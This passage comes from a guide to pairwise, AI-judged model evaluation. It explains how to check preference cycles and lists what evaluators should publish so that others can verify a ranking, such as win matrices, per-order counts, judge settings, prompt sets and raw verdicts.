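A reversal in a close pair may be noise, so each link of a suspected cycle still has to pass the test described earlier. These checks take the least work when the models' answers are already stored. Xu and colleagues were able to compare all 190 pairs of their 20 models because AlpacaEval had published the models' answers, so they only had to run the judging.

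### What to publish

A published order such as C, A, B gives readers no way to discover that B beats C. To let others check a ranking, evaluators should publish:

- **The full win matrix**, with empty cells for pairs that nobody compared. A win rate predicted by a statistical model should not fill an empty cell without a label.
- **The counts for each pair**, with wins, losses and ties listed separately for each order of the answers. Readers need these to calculate error bars, try another treatment of ties and look for position bias.
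- **The judge's exact version**, its instructions and its settings, including the temperature and the number of calls per pair.
- **The prompt set**, with its version, the kind of each prompt, and the models' answers and settings. Readers can then reweight the results or try another judge.
- **The rule for choosing pairs**, including the starting order and any random choices, because these can decide the result when there is a cycle.

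Lin and Lensenmayer's checklist also includes the raw comparison logs and a note of any verdicts that the evaluator filtered out or filled in later. The individual verdicts are the most useful, since readers can use them to rebuild the win matrix and see which prompts produce a cycle. Don-Yehiya and colleagues released about 900,000 judgements from their study.

An evaluator may keep some prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. The evaluator can still release the verdicts on those prompts, identifying each one only by number and category, and publish the text once the prompts are no longer in use.
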